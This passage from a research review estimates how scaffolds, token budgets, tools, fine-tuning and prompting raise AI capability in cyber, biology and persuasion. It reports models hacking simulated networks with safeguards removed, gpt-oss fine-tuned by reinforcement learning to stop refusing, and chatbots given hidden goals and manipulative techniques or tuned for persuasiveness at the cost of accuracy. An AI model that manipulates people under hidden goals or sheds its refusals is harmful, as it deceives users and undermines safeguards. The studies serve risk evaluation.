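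Results from complete scaffolds mostly suggest that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that *Harness-Bench* found this. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), published SWE-bench scores for GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. These scores come from different developers, and the Claude range combines two models.

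Because scores can't exceed 100%, comparing gains in percentage points can exaggerate this pattern. In Dan and colleagues' data, the choice of scaffold changed the score of the weakest model, Inkling, by 7.5 points (from 84.1% to 91.6%) and that of the stronger Kimi K3 by only 1.7 (from 96.0% to 97.7%). But the odds of success rose by a factor of 2.1 for Inkling and 1.8 for Kimi K3, so in odds the scaffold mattered almost as much to the stronger model.

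### Why so few results convert into training compute

Most of these experiments use commercial models that differ in post-training and whose developers don't disclose their compute, so we can rarely tell how fast scores rise with pretraining compute in a fixed scaffold. The experiments also lack a bare model to compare with, as do most agents in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, so any compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would depend on which scaffold served as the baseline. The most common benefit of a better scaffold is a lower cost per task, which the CEG doesn't count because it is a saving in inference compute.

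A scaffold may raise scores in one setting and lower them in another. On the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with one DeepSeek model, but on the larger set it scored 9 points lower with Qwen3.8-27B. The CEG of switching to OpenCode would be above 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second.

METR's 2024 results can be roughly converted into CEGs. In METR's most elaborate scaffold, GPT-4 scored about 26 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, roughly the gain from OpenAI's post-training. If GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the post-training had a CEG of about 10, and METR's 8-point scaffold gain had a CEG of 10^(8/26), or about 2. If the true scaffold gain was between 0 and 16 points, its CEG was between 1 and 4. METR had tuned its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4, which may have exaggerated the gap between the two models and made both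 CEG estimates too low.

The Nemotron models allow another rough estimate. Without a written plan, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 13.6% of SWE-bench and the 120-billion-parameter model solved 46.6%, so a fourfold increase in size added 33 points. At that rate, the 11.6 points that the plan added to the smaller model match the gain from making it 4^(11.6/33), or about 1.6, times larger. The same calculation gives about 1.9 for the ready-made tools. These factors are CEGs only if training compute rose in proportion to size and the models' post-training was equally good. For the largest model, the plan and the tools both lowered the score slightly, so the CEG would be below 1.

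With a 32,000-token window, the scaffold's gain can't be converted into training compute. Without context management, the three models, from smallest to largest, solved 9.4%, 11.4% and 6.4% of the tasks. The largest model solved 55.6% once the scaffold managed its context, but no amount of extra pretraining would have produced that gain if every larger model also ran out of context.

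## How much do tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning add in cyber, biology and chemistry?

Better scaffolds and larger token budgets raise AI agents' scores on hacking tests. In biology and chemistry, tools help most on tasks that need outside data. OpenAI fine-tuned one model for both biology and cyber, and the gain was larger in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing requests and could search the web. None of these experiments produced an estimate of compute-equivalent gain (CEG). In a laboratory trial, access to chatbots made little measurable difference to what novices could complete.

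### Scaffolds and token budgets in cyber

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold for cyber tasks. It changed the tool that runs the model's commands, rewrote the standing instructions and adapted the agent's design to longer tasks. The success rate on AISI's development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, similar to the 8 points that METR gained on general agent tasks in 2024. The gain may be smaller on tasks that weren't used to improve the scaffold.

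The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed, a 7.7-fold reduction. The reduction was in inference compute, and both scaffolds ran the same trained model, so this is not a CEG of 7.7.

The straight-line formula for the CEG also works with tokens in place of training compute. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points. If a tenfold budget adds t points, then a scaffold that adds d points is equivalent to multiplying the token budget by 10^(d/t). For a 10-point gain, that is 7.7 times as many tokens if t is about 11. The CEG depends on b, the number of points that tenfold training compute would add in the same scaffold, which AISI did not measure. For the same 10-point gain, the CEG would be about 3 if b were 20 and about 1.8 if b were 40.

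Another way to estimate a CEG is to assume a conversion rate between inference and pretraining compute. In his argument about reinforcement learning, Ord used a rough rate at which 1,000 times the inference compute matches 100 times the pretraining compute. At that rate, a 7.7-fold reduction in tokens corresponds to a CEG of about 4. But the rate comes from other tasks, and it probably differs between models, since AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

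AISI and the security company Irregular tested this by giving models much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used a scaffold that condensed the earlier part of the conversation. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks. Attempts at the larger budget cost about $10 on average and at most $60. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

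### The current level of cyber capability

AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. To keep results comparable over time, AISI uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so its results understate what the models can do.

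In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of tasks the best models could complete from about 2 hours to 14. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. Extra tokens did not help on a health benchmark, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

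These trends combine the effects of pretraining, post-training and longer inference. Comparing two versions of Claude Mythos Preview gives a hint about post-training. The later version completed both of AISI's simulated networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. Two versions of one model usually share most of their pretraining, so later training probably explains much of the improvement, but AISI does not report what changed.

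By December 2026, the best models could break into a much more secure simulated network without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
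|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models built or repaired some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. A model that can do this may depend less on the tools in its scaffold, but the test compared models rather than scaffolds.

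The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

### Knowledge and tools in biology and chemistry

AISI tests scientific knowledge with two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for biology and one for chemistry. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. In biology, the best models scored about 40% lower than the experts in 2022, overtook them in early 2024 and scored about 60% higher in 2025, with a score of about 61%.

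This improvement came over several generations of models, so we can't tell from it how much post-training contributed. The base model probably matters most for recalling facts, as Zhang and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro suggest. But AISI's questions also cover designing experiments and interpreting results, and the newer models' reasoning training may have helped with both.

Tools matter more when a task has several steps and requires information from outside the model. In one of AISI's tests, an agent uses web search and specialist software to retrieve genetic sequences from online databases. The agent receives the database keys in the easy version, but only a general description in the hard version, so it must work out which sequences it needs and where to find them. Models can now do both versions, but they still struggle to turn what they retrieve into a complete design, for example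 because they join the sequences in the wrong order.

AISI's trends report estimates that AI could shorten this kind of design work from weeks to days, and attributes this mainly to agents' ability to gather information from several sources and use specialist software. As with most agents in the 2023 survey, no CEG can be calculated for the tools' contribution, because a bare model cannot do the task at all. AISI does not report how much better the agents did than the same models without tools.

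### Worst-case fine-tuning of an open model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

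They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without weakening its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser to answer expert questions and find errors in laboratory procedures. For cyber, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition exercises in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a command line with security software and could browse the web.

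| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before fine-tuning | Frequent on one of four main tests | None |
| Benefit from web browsing | A main source of the gain | Useful only 4% of the time |
| Change in scores | Large on many tests | Slight and within the margin of error |
| Comparison with OpenAI's o3 | One point higher on one test, lower on the others | No higher on any test |

Much of the biology gain therefore came from access to abilities and information that already existed. On one set of questions, the released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of 20%. That difference has no meaningful CEG, because a larger model that refused every question would also score 0%.

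Fine-tuning also improved the model's biological skills, but not enough to match experts at debugging laboratory procedures, even though Wallace and colleagues had created training data to address that weakness. Majority voting did not raise its scores on the two biology tests where they tried it.

In cyber, gpt-oss failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, used tools incorrectly and gave up on promising approaches too soon, all of which are unrelated to security. It had already had extensive reinforcement learning as a general agent, and more practice on security challenges did little to fix these habits. Wallace and colleagues also tried training it on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose among several possible next actions, but neither method added more than 4 points. They estimate the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success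 rate on the professional-level set. On the simulated networks, every version scored 0% without hints.

AISI's two weeks of scaffold work added more than any of these methods, but on a different model and different tasks. Wallace and colleagues used basic scaffolds and acknowledge that other studies have improved performance with more elaborate ones that track progress and delegate work to helper agents. Their training sets were also fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. A determined attacker might therefore have gained more in either domain.

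The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) concludes that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cyber. OpenAI uses this level for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

This conclusion applies only to a 2025 model. Open-weight models have since become much stronger starting points for fine-tuning. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

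Fine-tuning may also restore abilities that developers tried to leave out. In October 2026, AISI found that filtering pretraining data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but might not survive fine-tuning. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was much milder, roughly halving the amount of some biology-related data. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction and performed similarly on general benchmarks.

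### Help for novices in the laboratory

In a cyber test the agent does all the work, but in a laboratory a person usually has to do the physical work, so a higher score for the model may not lead to a better result there.

AI models help people write experimental plans. AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible experimental procedure as a group with only the internet. The increase in the success rate is smaller than the increase in the odds. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible procedure, the odds ratio would imply 54% for the group with AI, or 2.7 times the share.

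The effect was much smaller when novices had to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core sequence.

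Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

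The researchers therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a more than twofold benefit. Partial progress gives a clearer sign that AI helped, since the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

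The models gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes on tasks that required exact analysis of DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video demonstrates manual technique better. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But heavier users were no more successful on the one task for which Hong and colleagues could test this. In AISI's own laboratory studies, however, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed.

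The trial compared people with and without AI, so it does not yield a CEG for any enhancement. It is also not direct evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models released before the trial began in June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with additional scaffolds and tools. They note that newer agents designed for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, which was one of the main weaknesses in the trial.

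Newer models may therefore help novices considerably more. But higher benchmark scores alone would not show this, because the models in the trial already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks.

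## How much do post-training and prompting add to persuasion?

In the largest experiment on the subject, a method that picks a chatbot's most persuasive reply made open-weight models more persuasive by about as much as 19 times the training compute would have. The persuasiveness of commercial models rose much less, but their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) could be about 2.5 or more than 90, depending on how quickly persuasion rises with compute. Later studies have conflicting results about which prompts and kinds of training help. A field experiment suggests that effects are much larger in conversations people are paid to have than in ordinary chatbot use.

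### How persuasion rises with training compute

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 19 language models could shift the views of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for 2 to 10 turns with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated the position again. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

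To isolate the effect of pretraining, Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on the same 100,000 general conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 points to persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Across all models, including commercial ones, it added 1.59 points (1.07 to 2.13). Among models that had only their developers' own post-training, it added 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85), which is compatible with no benefit from scale.

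Pretraining may still matter despite the low figure, because commercial models differ in post-training as well as in size, and the two effects are hard to separate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although those models used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much training compute, respectively. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted views by 8.6 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version beat the older one by 3.50 points, slightly more than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from 100 times the compute.

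An earlier experiment had suggested that making models larger would soon stop making them more persuasive. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested short messages by 24 models, covering ten US policy issues, on 25,982 Americans. Persuasion rose by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The paper calls this "sharply diminishing returns", because each further point requires a larger increase in size than the last. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

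In 2024, larger models seemed to be more persuasive mostly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. When the researchers adjusted for this, model size no longer predicted persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, which left little room for static messages to improve.

The 2025 results are less different than they seem, since they also follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But conversations may leave more room for improvement than single messages. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

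### Training a chatbot to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion post-training, meaning training or answer selection aimed specifically at changing attitudes. In one, supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment.

The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's view. At each turn, the chatbot drafts at least 12 replies and the reward model picks one. This resembles the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues used for maths problems, except that the reward model predicts a person's reaction instead of whether an answer is correct. Drafting 12 replies takes about 12 times the inference compute of drafting one.

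The researchers tested fine-tuning and a reward model on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The reward model added 2.32 points on average. Fine-tuning added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the two methods worked better together. The reward model raised the smaller Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

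The reward model helped commercial models less. It made no difference in one experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the next, for a weighted average of 0.63. Heavily post-trained models may write more uniform replies, leaving the reward model less to choose from. It also had to choose among replies that all followed the same persuasion strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues think it would probably do better if it could choose across strategies.

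### Conversion into training compute

The study reports its results in points and does not calculate CEGs, so the CEGs in the table are new calculations that apply the straight-line formula, 10^(d/b), to its published figures. The ranges reflect only the 95% interval for the slope b, not the uncertainty in the gain d.

| Change | Gain (d) | Points per tenfold compute (b) | CEG | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
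| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.83 | 19 | 11–43 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.26 | 1.83 | 1.4 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.59 | 28 | 12–140 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 | 1.59 | 1.9 | 1.6–2.5 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | 3.50 | 1.59 | 160 | 44–1,900 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 1.59 | 2.5 | 2.0–3.9 |
| Same gain, commercial models' slope | 0.63 | 0.32 | 93 | 2.2 to no upper limit |

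The estimate of 19 is the most reliable because both the gain and the slope come from open models with the same basic post-training, and these models span almost four orders of magnitude in training compute. The small Llama with the reward model roughly matched the older GPT-4o, which took an estimated 50 times as much training compute. That is close to the formula's result of about 44 for a gain of 3 points, but GPT-4o comes from a different family and had different post-training.

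The estimate of 160 is much less reliable. It assumes that the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in their post-training. It also extends the line to about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, and nobody knows whether the line continues that far. That is 13 times the estimated training compute of Grok 3, the largest model in the data.

For commercial models, the same gain of 0.63 points has a CEG of 2.5 if the slope is 1.59, or 93 if it is 0.32. These CEGs correspond to about seven months and almost three years of growth in frontier training compute. The slope of 0.32 probably understates the effect of pretraining, because it mixes differences in size with differences in post-training. The slope of 1.59 draws partly on much smaller models, and persuasion may rise more slowly at the frontier. The compute equivalent of the reward model's small benefit to commercial models is therefore almost unknown.

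The more reliable CEG of 19 corresponds to a shift of only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, because persuasion rises slowly with pretraining.

### Conflicting results on fine-tuning

A smaller experiment reached almost the opposite conclusion about which training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. They trained it in three stages:

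1. They fine-tuned it on web pages about conspiracy theories, because it still refused to make texts more persuasive.
2. They fine-tuned it on pairs of claims and persuasive arguments.
3. They used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In this case each pair held a more and a less persuasive argument for the same claim.

They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Each participant read neutral texts, texts from GPT-4, or texts from a model from one of the three stages, and every model tailored its texts to the reader. The second-stage model changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimisation added another 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

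Much of the disagreement over fine-tuning comes from the different baselines. Hackenburg and colleagues started with models that could already hold a conversation and argue a case, so imitating good conversations may have taught them little. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with one that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so some of the improvement may have come from repairing the model's writing. They also used different instructions in the two training stages, asking the model for its honest opinion of a text in the conspiracy stage and for a more persuasive version of the text in the persuasive stage.

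The results for preference optimisation and the reward model are compatible because the methods work differently. Preference optimisation changes the model, and Dalmiere and colleagues took their pairs from the same dataset as the fine-tuning, so the model had little new to learn at this stage. The reward model leaves the chatbot unchanged and chooses among its replies, using what it learned from tens of thousands of separate conversations. Its choice can also depend on what a person has just said, which is impossible with a static text. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that interactive formats were more persuasive than one-off messages when other factors were held constant, although it had few studies to compare.

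With about 170 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit from preference optimisation. The 95% interval for that effect runs from about −0.2 to 0.2 standard deviations, and the interval for fine-tuning runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and their data violated several assumptions of the statistical test they had planned. GPT-4's texts also had no more effect than the neutral ones, which is surprising given how persuasive GPT-4 Turbo's messages were in the 2024 experiment.

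We cannot calculate a CEG from these results because the study tested only one size of Llama, and a line from that model to GPT-4 would slope downwards.

### Prompts, facts and length

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. The most effective prompt, to present many facts and pieces of evidence, increased persuasion by 2.29 points (27%) over a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best prompt added 1.37 points. Prompts to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views before arguing, did worse than the basic instruction.

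The number of factual claims in a conversation seemed to explain much of this. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The reward model also made the open models use more claims. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion that the conditions caused, and for 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

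But the same prompt does not help every model. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on immigration and the minimum wage. They measured the change in the share of people who supported the model's position. The information prompt had no overall advantage:

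| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |

The drop for OpenAI's models is probably real, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information prompt in the earlier of the two experiments, although the individual estimates are imprecise. If more pretraining makes GPT-5 more persuasive, the information prompt's CEG is below 1 for that model, compared with 28 across the 2025 models.

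Chen and colleagues found that chatbots' suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a representative, were correlated with larger changes of opinion, while their use of sources and numbers was not. The suggestions may not have caused the changes, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone it has already convinced.

Reply length has a clearer effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with human persuaders, including champion debaters. With the information prompt, the models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they lost 4.2 points and only tied with debaters who had since been coached. Their factual claims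 per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

That loss is larger than the 3.19-point gain expected from 100 times the compute on the 2025 slope, although the models and participants were different. A tester who limits replies to 50 words could therefore seriously underestimate how persuasive a model is. Some of the benefit of post-training may come from teaching models to write longer, denser answers.

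### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments, a separate model checked 466,769 claims against web sources and rated 81% of them as accurate. The exceptions were concentrated among the most persuasive models and prompts:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
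| Reward model, open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | No clear change | +4.9 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Information prompt, newer GPT-4o | Increase | From 78% to 62% |

Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the combination of model, prompt and training. The average effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conditions. About 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

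False claims were probably a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason for the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People seemed largely unable to notice false claims, since the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

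Accuracy matters more when the position is false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Models told to give only accurate information were much less able to promote it, probably because there is little true evidence for most conspiracy theories.

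GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories, so its results do not show what it could do. The same problem arose with gpt-oss on some biology questions.

### Does reasoning training help?

The evidence on how reasoning training affects persuasiveness is indirect. Grok 4 was trained with extensive reinforcement learning and scored roughly twice as high as o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. But in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models. Doing well on questions with checkable answers evidently does not guarantee that a model is persuasive.

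Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, and GPT-5, which can. GPT-5 did better on the minimum wage and worse on immigration. This difference cannot be attributed to reasoning, because the models were tested in different experiments, and in the second the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. A better test would use one model, with reasoning switched on for some participants and off for others.

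Reasoning training could also help indirectly by improving a model's understanding of what other people think, although reasoning models' results on theory-of-mind tests are mixed. It is unclear how much understanding the user better would help. In the 2025 experiments, giving models information about the participant's views, in some cases along with training on demographic and political details, added only 0.43 points on average.

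### Persuasion and manipulation

A model can change people's attitudes through rational persuasion or manipulation, and the change alone doesn't show which it used. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound arguments, and leaves the person free to weigh them.

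They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investment and health supplements. One prompt gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear. Another gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model.

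In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the prompt asked for such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it did not. Yet the rate at which people changed their policy views did not differ significantly between the two prompts. Both prompts worked better than the information cards.

Results in the other fields were less consistent. On investments, the manipulative prompt did better at strengthening people's existing views, but not at reversing them. On health, it reversed more views than the other prompt or the cards did. Without that prompt, the model was less effective than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

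A prompt can therefore make a model several times more manipulative without making it more persuasive. Counting manipulative replies measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics, but only an experiment with people can measure whether those tactics work. Even an experiment would measure the combined effect of manipulation and ordinary persuasion. The evaluation covers a single model, so it does not provide the slope needed to calculate a CEG for manipulation or persuasion.

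### From attitudes to behaviour

People who change their minds don't necessarily act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI models could get 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions and donate to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and prompts that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero.

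The information prompt was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for gaining signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while behaviour changed mainly among those who did. A CEG for attitudes is therefore a poor guide to how much the same technique would increase action.

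The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later.

Outside a paid conversation, the effect may be much smaller from the start. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate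 the threat to democracies, since a chatbot can't force people to sit through an argument.

Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world at all. Kalla's experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a hidden attempt to persuade has little effect when the subject comes up only now and then. It doesn't show what would happen if people willingly discussed politics with a chatbot for months.

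A CEG might not reveal this problem. If people are a tenth as attentive outside a study, the benefits of a reward model and of more pretraining might both shrink tenfold. The reward model's benefit would then fall from 2.3 points to about 0.2, but the ratio d/b would stay the same, and so would the CEG of 19.

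## Why do some capabilities gain more than others?

Reinforcement learning tends to help most when a computer can check the answers and the model already gets some right. Tools help when a task depends on something the model lacks, such as up-to-date information. Developers' choices also matter, because many capabilities improve little until developers train models on them directly. These explanations are hard to separate, since developers prefer to train on tasks that are easy to check. Most of the evidence is in percentage points and lacks the scaling data needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

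### Cheap and expensive rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and even small training runs involve many attempts. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes runs with 5,000 problems, 15 passes through them and 8 attempts at each problem per pass, which requires 600,000 rewards. In maths and programming, software can supply these rewards. Measuring influence over people takes much more human time. The persuasion reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations, which would have taken participants about 8,400 hours at nine minutes each.

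Being easy to check does not guarantee that a capability will gain from post-training, so the difficulty of checking answers does not appear to be the main constraint. It could explain why reasoning models improved much more at maths than at creative writing in Epoch AI's benchmark comparison. But the same models barely improved at guessing a photograph's location, which is as easy to check as a maths answer. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 questions that involved neither maths nor programming, and the model's scores on a group of medical, legal, financial and fact-checking tests fell.

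For tasks without a single right answer, developers have long used reward models trained on human preferences, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that these models need many human comparisons and can reward superficial features, such as an answer's length. They instead had a language model write a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. For example, an answer that misses only the second of three criteria weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 gets a reward of 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. In the version that worked best, a judge model reads the whole checklist and gives the answer a single mark out of ten.

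The table shows how well a 7-billion-parameter model did on 1,000 HealthBench conversations after training with different rewards. HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians.

| Basis for the judge's mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall impression | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written checklist, no reference answer | 32.0% |
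| Human-written checklist | 34.8% |
| Model-written checklist based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written checklists worked about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had a good answer to work from, so someone still has to know what a good answer looks like. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

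A checklist can only reward what its author believes makes an answer good, and those beliefs can be wrong for persuasion. For example, models told to appeal to users' moral values were less persuasive than models simply told to persuade.

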